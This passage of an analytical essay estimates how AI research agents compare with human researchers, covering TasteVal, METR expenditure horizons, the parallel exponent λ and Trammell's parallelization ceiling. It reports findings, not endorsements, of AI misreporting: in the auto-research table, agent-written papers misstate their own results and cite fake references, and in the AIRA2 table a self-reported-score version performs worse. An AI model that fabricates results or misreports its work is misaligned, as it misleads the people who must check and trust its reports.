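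So a taste multiplier of 16 could enter the product as 16, 1,800 or 10,000. Using 16 is a mistake if the estimate later discounts the total for parallel work. Under Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, that discount would reduce the 16 to a 2.3-fold gain in speed, because it would treat better taste as extra people working in parallel. An estimate can avoid this by leaving taste out of the headcount and multiplying the speed of research by it at the end. AI Futures Project does something similar by modelling taste separately, and it calls the number of parallel workers "a much less natural unit".

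The gain in ability from a better model is also uncertain. Davidson and Houlden estimated how many doublings of the number of copies would be as useful as one doubling of training efficiency. They settled on 2, between the roughly 1.7 suggested by small machine learning experiments and the roughly 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. On that estimate, training a model twice as efficiently is as useful as having four times as many copies.

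Davidson later compared his assumptions with the survey and the ranks above. His model implied that a tenfold gain in effective training compute makes research about 4 times as fast. On Greenblatt's scale, the same gain improves rank 20-fold, which covers 1.3 of the three powers of ten between the median and the best. If the whole gap multiplies research speed by 6.25, the gain multiplies it by 6.25^(1.3/3), or about 2.2. Davidson concluded that he might have given quality too much weight. But the lower number oddly implies that a company would do better to run twice as many copies than to double the effective compute used in training. It is also probably too low, because on Greenblatt's scale part of each gain goes into copies and speed.

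### How many students equal Alec Radford?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating research labour as a single variable. Doing so implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible.

His alternative divides AI research into many tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and only humans can do the rest. The tasks are complements, and how much a shortage of work on one holds back the others depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 0 the scarcest task sets the pace completely, and as σ approaches 1, plentiful work on some tasks makes up for more and more of the shortage elsewhere. With L human researchers and an unlimited amount of AI labour, research labour can't exceed:

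**ceiling = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))**

Tadepalli's main value for σ is 0.61. With that value, if AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling is about 5.9 times L. All the human researchers can move to the other half, which doubles the work done on each of those tasks, and the unlimited work on the automated half raises the total by another factor of about 3. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, moving the researchers contributes a factor of 10 and the unlimited work a factor of about 37, so the ceiling is about 370 times L.

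Real laboratories don't have unlimited AI labour. In the opening case from Forethought, the AI workers supply 900 times the labour of the 1,000 humans. If the humans stay and the AI workers can do only half the tasks, Tadepalli's full formula gives a total of about 5.8 times the original labour. If the AI workers can do 90% of the tasks, the total is about 200 times the original. More copies could still nearly double the total at 90%, but would add almost nothing at half.

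The value of σ matters a great deal. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy, and considers values from 0 to 0.83. Models like GATE base their values on how machines and workers replace each other across the economy, and AI research could be quite different.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling at σ = 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 | Ceiling at σ = 0.83 |
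|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 5.9x | 59x |
| 75% | 4x | 35x | 3,500x |
| 90% | 10x | 370x | 760,000x |

The share of tasks automated is also hard to observe. Anthropic has divided its model research and development into 378 task categories and rated how automated each one is, but it has published only totals. Tadepalli therefore estimates how fast the share grows from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. He calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. With σ at 0.61, one doubling raises the ceiling about tenfold, and the horizon has doubled every four to seven months.

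The ceiling therefore rises quickly, and the amount of AI labour often lags behind it. Tadepalli asks whether progress would keep accelerating with no new chips or human researchers. For that to happen, the range of tasks AI can do and its efficiency on each task must both improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. Both do so in 49% of his simulations. In 80% of them, efficiency is the tighter limit. So although he initially objects that numbers can't replace quality, his results suggest that the supply of labour is more likely to limit research than the range of tasks AI can do.

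His objection still partly applies to his own model. In the model, a team that can't do some necessary task produces nothing, however large it is. But if the students can do every task, even badly, enough of them will still match Radford, because the model treats quality and cost as interchangeable within each task. Tadepalli admits this and argues that the assumption is easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. The assumption seems right for fixing bugs, where several attempts by a mediocre programmer may well be enough, but wrong for choosing a research direction, which is presumably what made Radford valuable.

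He also concedes that the model is of little use for studying AI that surpasses the best humans. It treats superhuman research taste as only a gain in efficiency, so it leaves out the kind of acceleration that the AI Futures Project expects to matter most. It also can't describe full automation, because it assumes that some tasks always remain for humans, and it sets no limit on experiments.

Davidson and Tadepalli agree that a great researcher may be able to do things that no number of ordinary researchers could. Tadepalli's ceiling is more useful while AI still can't do part of the job, because it shows when more copies stop helping. Once AI can do the whole job, the ceiling disappears, and Davidson's conversion is reasonable for small improvements with measurable effects.

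A superintelligent AI researcher is far outside that range. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that AI would eventually make discoveries that human civilisation never could, and the ratio to human researchers would then become infinite. They admit they don't know how to handle this. For a laboratory with a million such researchers, Davidson and Houlden's exchange rate gives a headcount of 10 billion top human researchers. It is clearer to write "a million researchers, each with 16 times the taste of the best human", because a reader who doubts the 16 can then replace it.

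## How AI researchers score in direct tests against human experts

In October 2026, Sherburn and Oliver Jaffe of P-Zero Research used a benchmark called TasteVal to test AI models against human experts, giving both the same research problems and the same computing power. TasteVal covers one part of research taste, the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from them after someone else has chosen the problem.

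TasteVal has eight tasks, which include choosing training data, training language models from scratch and making a model resist hostile prompts. The tasks are secret so that no model can train on them, but the paper describes one that didn't make the final set. That task provides about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, full of spam, cookie notices and nearly empty pages. The researcher picks 500 million tokens, and a fixed script trains a small language model on them. The score depends on how well that model predicts good-quality text, with every language counting equally. Chinese has 1.47 billion tokens and Zulu only 12 million, so the researcher has to decide how strictly to filter each language and how often to repeat text from the scarce ones.

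### Separating judgement from coding

A test of the whole job would mix research taste with programming skill, so in TasteVal the model being tested never writes experiment code. It describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, builds it, runs it and reports the results. The human experts direct the same agent, which isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model. The agent gives no research advice and doesn't supply important details that a description leaves out.

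Each run gets 40 hours of computing on a single H100 and at most 120 hours of elapsed time. The researcher can run only one experiment at a time, but has no set limit on reading and thinking. Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, six times each on every task.

The 24 experts had done research related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before starting. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

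### The compute multiplier

Two researchers rarely finish with the same score, so TasteVal compares how much computing each needs to reach the same one. If the best expert uses all 40 GPU hours to reach a certain score and a model reaches it after 20, the model's compute multiplier is 40 ÷ 20, or 2. If the model never reaches the expert's score, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. If the model took all 40 hours to reach that score and the expert passed it after 10, the multiplier is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25.

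Comparing models directly with experts works badly when the models are far from the experts' level. Sherburn therefore compares the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5.0, then converts the results into multiples of the expert standard.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
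| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose interval is entirely above the experts' level. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between them. Sherburn is more confident in the trend than in any single model's number.

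The coding agent doesn't seem to have distorted the results. When Opus 4.8 did the whole job itself, including the coding, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the agent.

An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, including the GPU, while an average expert attempt cost $9,123, nearly all of it salary. The price of one expert attempt would therefore pay for about 32 runs, each 2.3 times as good, but many of them would probably find the same improvements. They would also use 32 times as much experiment compute, about 1,280 GPU hours, so the saving matters much more to a laboratory that is short of researchers than to one that is short of GPUs.

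The runs also measure task speed directly, which is rare. The median model run took 48 hours, and the median expert worked 67 hours. At eight hours a day, 67 hours is more than eight working days, or about 12 days including weekends, so the models were roughly six times as fast in calendar time. They could hardly have been much faster, because nearly every run included 40 hours of GPU time.

### How the models and the experts worked

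The best models did well despite some poor experimental habits. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to pack several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom dropped an idea halfway through. The experts usually changed one thing at a time and proposed about 49 experiments per attempt, twice as many as Opus 5.5.

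Some of these habits improve when a model thinks for longer. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest effort setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the highest. Sherburn also tried a version that could not sit idle during an experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens. It often wrote down numerical predictions in advance, and the conditions for stopping a run. Its multiplier was 1.38 times that of the ordinary version at the highest setting, and it cost 53% more. The interval for that ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. If the quality figure in an estimate comes from the highest effort setting, the number of copies should be based on token use at that setting too.

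### Why the two trends differ

The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval: 1.7 to 5.0 months). Before that it doubled every 14 months. Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant change of pace.

The two measures differ because scores rise quickly at the start of a run and slowly towards the end. Suppose the score grows with the sixth root of the computing used. A researcher who gets as much from one GPU hour as the experts get from 2.3 would finish with a score only 15% higher, close to the 14% by which Opus 5.5 beat the experts. Doubling the score would take 64 times as much computing.

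The shape of the curve may also explain part of the apparent acceleration. An expert passes a weak model's final score within the first few hours, while the expert's score is still climbing steeply. A stronger model's final score, close to the expert's own, falls on the flat part of the curve, where each small gain is equivalent to many more GPU hours. Steady improvement in score could therefore produce a sudden acceleration in the compute multiplier as models approached the experts' level. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold while the final score rose by a factor of 1.6. The hours saved are real, but it would be risky to assume that the multiplier will keep doubling every three months.

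The compute multiplier is still the better measure for a labour estimate, because it describes how much of an input a researcher needs to get a given result. The scale of the scores depends on how bad a submission the test's designers chose as zero, so a score of 1.14 doesn't mean 14% more research.

The 2.3 figure describes experiment compute, though, so it should be left out of the headcount, like other measures of taste. It also applies to experiments run one after another on the same hardware. With less than half the GPUs, Opus 5.5 might not match the expert in the same time, because it would have fewer results to learn from along the way.

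Sherburn puts the trend into the AI Futures Model to show how much it could matter. In Daniel Kokotajlo's settings for that model, research taste doubles with about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on TasteVal it has recently doubled every 4.6 points. Using the lower number moves the median arrival of artificial superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. The chance that improvements in taste alone would be enough to keep progress accelerating rises from 51% to 88%. Sherburn calls this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that the recent trend continues and that the skills TasteVal leaves out improve just as quickly.

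### What TasteVal leaves out

Scoring a submission usually takes less than ten minutes and has little random noise, and every task fits on one GPU. Work at a leading laboratory often takes longer to check and involves far larger training runs. It also rarely comes with a reliable measure of success, so researchers have to build their own.

Sherburn tested that last difference by hiding the scoring method from the models on four of the tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the much weaker Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts knew how the scoring worked. If Opus 5.5's multiplier fell by the same proportion as Opus 5.0's, it would be about 1.1, roughly level with the best expert.

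The expert standard is based on an average of only three experts per task, so one excellent or lucky attempt can set it. Comparing the best human attempt with a model's average run also puts the models at a disadvantage. But the best of three experienced researchers is probably not as good as the best researcher at a leading company. The 2.3 therefore doesn't show where Opus 5.5 falls on a scale that starts from the best human.

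The tasks also gave little opportunity to show originality. An AI model sorted 540 of the models' chosen submissions by how new their methods were, and found none with a major component that was missing from the existing literature. The experts' submissions had none either. Of these, 72% combined known components, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% changed a component. Forty GPU hours may be too little time for an invention to improve results. With a year and a larger budget, the experts might have outperformed the models.

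### When people become better value

In July 2026, METR proposed measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent is better value, and above it people are. METR assumes that agents find the easy improvements cheaply but stop finding new ones sooner than people do.

METR estimated how much human work it takes to improve the record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR interviewed two of the most successful contestants about six of their records, which had taken around 142 hours of work and improved the time by a total of 9.8%. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates for the other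 records and concluded that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or very roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each and had them start from a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, because their apparent improvements were random variation. Opus 4.8 did best, with an expenditure horizon of about $3,300, followed by GPT-5.5 with $2,300. That made Opus 4.8 worth about 22 hours of a skilled contestant's time on this problem, compared with the roughly 1,650 hours people had spent on the whole contest.

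These figures depend heavily on the cost of human progress. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if a 1% improvement cost people $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost $10,000. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up came from changes worth keeping, and described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". However, the comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage by including GPUs, which made up most of their spending, while the human figure covers only labour.

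An expenditure horizon is a reason not to simply multiply by the number of copies. If Opus 4.8 does as well as a person for the first $3,300 of spending and then gets stuck, a hundred copies with $3,300 each would mostly get stuck in the same place. They would equal a hundred researchers only if they had a hundred separate problems to work on.

Later results on different tasks were much better for AI. Sherburn plotted scores against total spending for four TasteVal tasks. Opus 5.5 beat the experts at lower cost throughout the range, so the curves never crossed and the model had no expenditure horizon. METR had anticipated this, and thinks AI research would count as automated by many definitions if the same became true of leading laboratories' work in general.

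This is easier on TasteVal, where researchers start from a deliberately weak solution, whereas METR's agents had to improve on 78 records, some of which already included contributions from AI. Opus 5.5 is also a stronger model than Opus 4.8, which didn't quite match the experts on TasteVal. Running Opus 5.5 from the same NanoGPT record would help show how much of the change came from the model and how much from the tasks.

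### Open-ended projects

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the whole research process in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026). In May 2026 they gave three coding agents 13 computer science topics and asked each agent for three papers on every topic. The agents chose their own questions, ran the experiments and wrote up the results, producing 117 papers for about $9 each.

An automatic reviewer that read only the papers gave those by Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, an average score of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the average human submission to a leading machine learning conference. But the reviewer barely distinguished good human papers from bad ones. Its scores for accepted and rejected papers were only 0.25 points apart, compared with 1.52 points for human reviewers.

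The papers did worse when reviewers could also examine the code and results, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 was good enough for a top conference. They identified poor experiments as the main weakness:

| Problem | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper doesn't match the actual results or code | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Fake or incorrect references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
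| Experiments too small to support the claims | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Experiments differ from the plan | 21% | 18% | 33% |

More computing power didn't raise Codex's average review score. When it repeated eight of the topics on eight H100s instead of one older GPU, the average fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26.

All three models are now old. On TasteVal, Opus 4.6 had a multiplier of 0.40, GPT-5.4 had 0.21 and Kimi K2.5 had 0.09, so Opus 5.5 is nearly six times as good at experiments as the best of them. The fabrication results are harder to update because TasteVal gives a researcher little chance to invent results. The coding agent runs the official scoring program and reports the number. A laboratory that gives its AI researchers the whole job doesn't automatically get that protection. If a third of its papers contained false results, people or other AI systems would have to check every paper,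 and that work would reduce the laboratory's total in human equivalents.

Models also seem to be weak at choosing which problem to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. The test measures agreement with researchers, not whether a proposal would have succeeded, so a model with better judgement than the researchers could score lower because of it. Still, a score this close to guessing is more likely to reflect poor judgement than superhuman insight.

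Newer models have the same difficulty with work that is hard to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's latest tests of skills needed for AI research. One task was to design new tests of AI ability. METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR nevertheless rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. These judgements are consistent only if a design can pass METR's bar without its staff considering it useful.

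Companies' own records suggest a similar gap between benchmarks and daily work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmark trends would predict. He calculates that the predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The models can still do a lot of useful work in short pieces, so their productivity doesn't fall by the same factor. But people have to divide up the work and check it more often, which brings back the waiting time that a high running-hours factor leaves out.

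These tests support using different quality figures for different parts of the job. Opus 5.5 is probably better than a good human expert at designing experiments on a well-defined problem with quick feedback. A figure below 1 seems more reasonable for choosing problems and judging work that is hard to check. A single average would hide the part of the job most likely to limit a fully automated team.

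### Proofs of famous conjectures

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI can surpass good researchers. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies and researchers used AI to prove three conjectures that leading mathematicians had failed to settle. The Unique Games Conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers.

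These proofs show high quality in the sense used in the last term of the simple product, because adding more human researchers had not been enough to find them. But we can't calculate a number for quality from them, because a productivity ratio compares the time people and AI need for the same result, and no person had reached these results. The decades mathematicians spent on these problems can't be used as the human time, since much of that work produced methods that later proofs could use. There is also no intermediate score for comparing two researchers, as there is in TasteVal, because a conjecture stays unproved until the last step.

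A ratio would also have to count failed attempts, which mostly attract little attention even when they use a lot of computing power. And it would have to separate the AI's contribution from that of the people who chose the problem and guided the work. Someone who picks a conjecture that is within reach, or suggests a promising approach, may save an AI system a lot of searching.

Proofs also resemble the tasks on which AI already does best, since a computer can check a formal proof step by step. An AI system that proves a famous conjecture may still be poor at deciding which experiment a laboratory should spend its next month on. The proofs are a good reason not to cap quality at the level of the best human when estimating research labour, at least where checking takes little effort, but they don't justify any particular multiplier above that level.

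## What is lost and gained when many copies work at once

The simple product counts a thousand researchers as a thousand times one researcher. A real group gets less done than that. The parallel exponent, λ, measures the loss:

**serial-equivalent labour = speed × number^λ**

The result is how fast one researcher of the same skill would have to work to match the whole group. If λ is 1, the group loses nothing. If λ is 0.5, 100 researchers at normal speed match one researcher at ten times normal speed. Working hours, like speed, go outside the exponent because an instance's work at night doesn't overlap with its work during the day.

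The opening case has 30 times as many workers, each working 30 times as fast, so the simple product of workers and speed rises 900-fold. If λ is 0.5, serial-equivalent labour rises by a factor of 30 × 30^0.5, or about 164.

Growth models often apply the exponent to all research labour, including speed, which would reduce the 900 to 30. That reduction is too large. If AI let the same staff finish every project in half the time, serial-equivalent labour would double, because there would be no new colleagues whose work could overlap with theirs.

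The formula also helps in choosing between many slow copies and fewer fast ones. If λ is 0.5, the deployment that AI 2027 forecasts for early 2027 supplies about twice as much serial-equivalent labour as the same chips running as many copies as they can hold.

### From one researcher to a thousand

Ryan Greenblatt checks proposed values of λ by comparing extra researchers with extra speed. He tried this on 0.4, which another forecaster had suggested as a median. At 0.4, having ten times as many researchers is equivalent to working 2.5 times as fast, so a company with 1,000 average researchers does as well as one with 100 who each work 2.5 times as fast. Greenblatt finds this fairly reasonable. But it also implies that the 1,000 do only as well as a single average researcher working 16 times as fast, which he finds implausible. At 0.2, one researcher working four times as fast would match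 the 1,000, which he calls crazy.

λ covers only the trade-off between speed and the number of researchers, so this comparison has to hold skill fixed. Greenblatt can just about imagine the best researcher at OpenAI, sped up 16 times, competing with the whole company, but that person would have an advantage in skill as well as speed.

Both of his reactions to 0.4 can be right if λ falls as the group grows. Suppose λ is 0.8 up to ten researchers, 0.6 from ten to 100, and 0.4 from 100 to 1,000. These three tenfold increases multiply the equivalent speed by 6.3, 4 and 2.5, so 1,000 researchers match one researcher working at 63 times normal speed. That is much easier to believe than the 16 times that results if λ is 0.4 throughout, and the last tenfold increase still multiplies speed by 2.5.

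Later copies might also add less than earlier ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a growing population of AI researchers could take on the most easily divided tasks first, leaving later arrivals with work that is harder to share out.

Greenblatt's own median for λ is about 0.55 for groups of the size that matters, though he thinks 0.4 is also plausible. But a value that is right for the step from 100 people to 1,000 may be wrong for the step from 1,000 to a million. That second step would increase speed another 16-fold if λ stayed at 0.4, but only fourfold if λ dropped to 0.2.

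### Where the values come from

The exponent comes from growth economics, where Charles Jones and others call the effect "stepping on toes". One widely used value is three quarters, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes from a study of research productivity by Bloom and colleagues, who assumed the value rather than measuring it.

Long-run data can't easily settle the value of λ, because its effect is hard to separate from that of ideas getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues estimated the exponent for the second effect in the American economy from 1930 to 2015 as 3.1 if λ is 1, and 2.4 if λ is 0.75. Dividing each exponent by its λ gives about 3.1 and 3.2. Under either pair of values, keeping growth steady takes a little over 3% more researchers for every 1% that technology advances, so both pairs fit the same history. But if the number of researchers suddenly rises a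 thousandfold, progress at first goes 1,000 times as fast if λ is 1, and 178 times as fast if λ is 0.75.

Economists have also estimated the exponent directly, by comparing the new knowledge produced with the resources used to produce it. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined these estimates and found an average of only about 0.2, along with some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tend to be higher when a study measures research resources by labour, and lower when it covers only rich countries. An average over such different studies is a poor guide to how well colleagues in one laboratory divide their work.

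The evidence on AI software is no firmer. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates of the returns to research in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. These returns combine λ with the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The ranges are wide enough to include both self-sustaining progress and progress that fizzles out, and the essay describes large problems in measuring both inputs and outputs. Because the data can't determine the combination, they can't determine λ by itself either.

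Forecasters have mostly used values between 0.2 and 0.7. The table shows how much the choice matters.

| λ | Basis | 1,000 researchers match one at | Gain in the opening case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Average in Sequeira and Neves | 4x speed | 59x |
| 0.3 | Implied by Davidson and Houlden's main assumptions | 8x | 83x |
| 0.4 | The median that Greenblatt checked | 16x | 117x |
| 0.55 | Greenblatt's own median for large groups | 45x | 195x |
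| 0.7 | Top of the forecasters' range | 126x | 324x |
| 0.75 | Bloom and colleagues' assumption | 178x | 385x |

Some of the lower values of λ probably also account for a shortage of experiment compute. Greenblatt suspects that the forecaster who proposed 0.4 was allowing for this. An estimate that used such a λ and also limited experiments separately would count the same loss twice.

For a laboratory of about today's size, something between 0.4 and 0.7 seems defensible. Nobody has evidence for a workforce of millions.

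### A ceiling on useful parallel work

Even with a low λ, the formula puts no upper limit on research speed, because each tenfold increase in a laboratory's researchers multiplies its speed by the same factor. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right.

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, starts from a difference between research and ordinary production. A company that doubles its factories, workers and materials can at least double its output. But if a second research team repeats the first team's work, the second copy of the discovery is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only to the extent that they can split the work into different useful pieces, do them at the same time and combine the results.

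He gives the example of trying to make a factory's robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over. A good enough simulation of the production line would let them run many of the tests at once, but until somebody builds one, adding engineers can't replace those steps.

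Trammell therefore adds a second input, "parallelization technology", which is anything that lets researchers divide, coordinate and recombine their work, such as the simulation in the factory or software that manages teams of AI agents. The scarcer of the two inputs determines how fast research proceeds.

Suppose a laboratory's methods can use at most 100,000 researchers at once, and λ is 0.5 up to that ceiling. At the ceiling, the laboratory matches one researcher working at 316 times normal speed. Without a ceiling, the formula gives 1,000 times for a million researchers and about 3,200 times for 10 million. With the ceiling, the figure stays at 316 in both cases.

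Trammell gives two reasons to expect a ceiling in AI research. First, experiments consist partly of calculations that have to wait for earlier ones, and extra chips allow more experiments at once without making any of them shorter. Second, a million researchers have to come up with a million distinct plans, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Running every possible experiment at once isn't feasible, because even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models.

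Whether the ceiling matters depends on how fast it rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- **It rises at least as fast as research labour.** The ceiling never gets in the way, and the usual models are right.
- **It rises faster than technology in general but more slowly than research labour.** Progress still accelerates without limit, but takes longer to do so.
- **It rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth.** Automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

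A laboratory could quickly become able to run more AI researchers than it can use. Suppose it can run and use 100,000 at first. If the number it can run grows 25-fold a year and the number it can use grows fivefold, then after two years it can run 62.5 million but use only 2.5 million. The other 96% would add nothing as extra parallel workers, but the laboratory could use their chips to run faster or smarter copies instead.

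The argument that a ceiling exists is convincing, but Trammell doesn't estimate where it is. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so we can learn little about the ceiling from past growth. He also expects automation to raise the ceiling considerably, because AI researchers can start from the same weights and context, and can share code and experiment logs without years of education. If this one-time jump is large enough, a laboratory could get through most of an intelligence explosion before the ceiling mattered.

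He proposes an experiment in which researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, and measure each group's progress over the same fixed period. Starting every group from the same point would keep the losses from parallel work separate from the effect of ideas getting harder to find over time. The results would show the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat each other's work or spend their time coordinating. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far money and effort can move that point.

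Trammell also suggests studying the NanoGPT records that people have already set. If the improvements work independently, different people could have found them at the same time. If many of them help only when earlier ones are in place, contestants probably had to find them in order.

Either study would need few resources compared with what depends on the answer. But a low ceiling on NanoGPT wouldn't prove that a laboratory's ceiling is low, because a single small problem can probably absorb far fewer researchers than a laboratory's whole programme.

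### A company full of Avas

The values of λ in the table are based mostly on reasoning about people, and copies differ from people in some ways that raise λ and others that lower it.

The main loss is variety. Trammell writes that even if every instance of Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, their biases would be highly correlated, and a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr together. Suppose each of ten researchers has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw in a plan. At least one of them will notice it 97% of the time if their chances are independent, but only 30% of the time if they are copies that all overlook the same things.

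Real copies are somewhere in between, since instances vary from run to run. For groups that pool their judgement by averaging, there is a standard formula:

**effective number of independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)**

If the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ, n copies are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent opinions. With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 copies are worth about nine independent opinions, and no number of copies is worth more than ten. The formula applies when many copies consider the same question, not when each one debugs a different program, so shared blind spots probably do a laboratory more harm when it chooses directions and reviews work than when it carries the work out.

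The case for copying is clearest in a thought experiment in which a company can either make 100 copies of Ava, a talented machine learning researcher who works there, or hire 100 more engineers. The copies lack the new ideas and training that outsiders would bring, but they can retrain and develop ideas of their own, as engineers do anyway. The copies are also all equally good, whereas hiring uses up a fixed pool of talent. The company presumably takes the best candidates first, so each new hire tends to be a little worse than the last.

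This probably makes the economists' headcount-based estimates of λ too low for copies, whatever their other faults. Suppose a company hires until it has ten times as many researchers, and the newcomers are on average half as good as the original staff. Its labour has then grown 5.5-fold. If research goes 2.5 times as fast, an estimate based on headcount would put λ at 0.4. An estimate based on the growth in labour would put it at 0.54, which is the figure that applies to researchers of equal skill. Greenblatt's check doesn't need this correction, since it already assumes equal skill.

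Copies also need no training period, and Trammell adds that they presumably won't leave to start a competing company, which is a large advantage in some growth models.

A critic of the Ava argument accepts that a few copies would increase output almost in proportion to their number. With thousands, the critic says, the company would become a "literal groupthink factory", with Ava's blind spots built into everything it did. Both views fit a λ that starts near 1 and falls as the number of copies grows, so the two sides disagree less than it seems.

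A laboratory can also reduce the similarity between instances by assigning them different roles, giving them different things to read or mixing models from several developers. Trammell expects further training to eventually make teams of AI researchers more varied than human teams, since neural networks are much easier to change than brains. As of 2026, however, he considers the similarity between instances a severe limitation.

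### What happens when agents work in teams

The closest thing so far to Trammell's experiment comes from Meta. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) built a system that enters past machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. They ran it on 30 competitions with different numbers of AI workers, each with its own GPU. A coordinating program kept every solution and its score. Whenever a worker became free, the program gave it a good earlier solution to improve, or sometimes two to combine.

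In another version, eight workers shared nothing, and each began from scratch every time. In a further version, the agents shared solutions but reported their own scores, instead of having a separate program calculate them on hidden data. The table gives the average percentage of human competitors that each version beat.

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
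| Four workers, sharing | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| Eight workers, sharing | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Eight workers, not sharing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Eight workers, sharing, self-reported scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Eight workers who shared with each other did slightly better in 3 hours than one worker did in 24, with the same total GPU time, so λ was about 1 or higher between one worker and eight. A single worker tends to get stuck improving one mediocre idea, while a group keeps working on several. The group's lead grew with time, reaching 7.5 points after 144 GPU-hours each.

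Nearly all the gain came from the first four workers. Going from four to eight added 3 points after 3 hours and no clear gain after 24. The scores still had room to rise, since the four-worker version gained 5 points between 24 and 72 hours. Each average has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the exact pattern is uncertain, but λ appears to fall quickly.

Without sharing, the extra workers added little in the long run. After 72 hours, eight isolated workers led a single worker by less than 2 points, while eight who shared led by 12.5 points.

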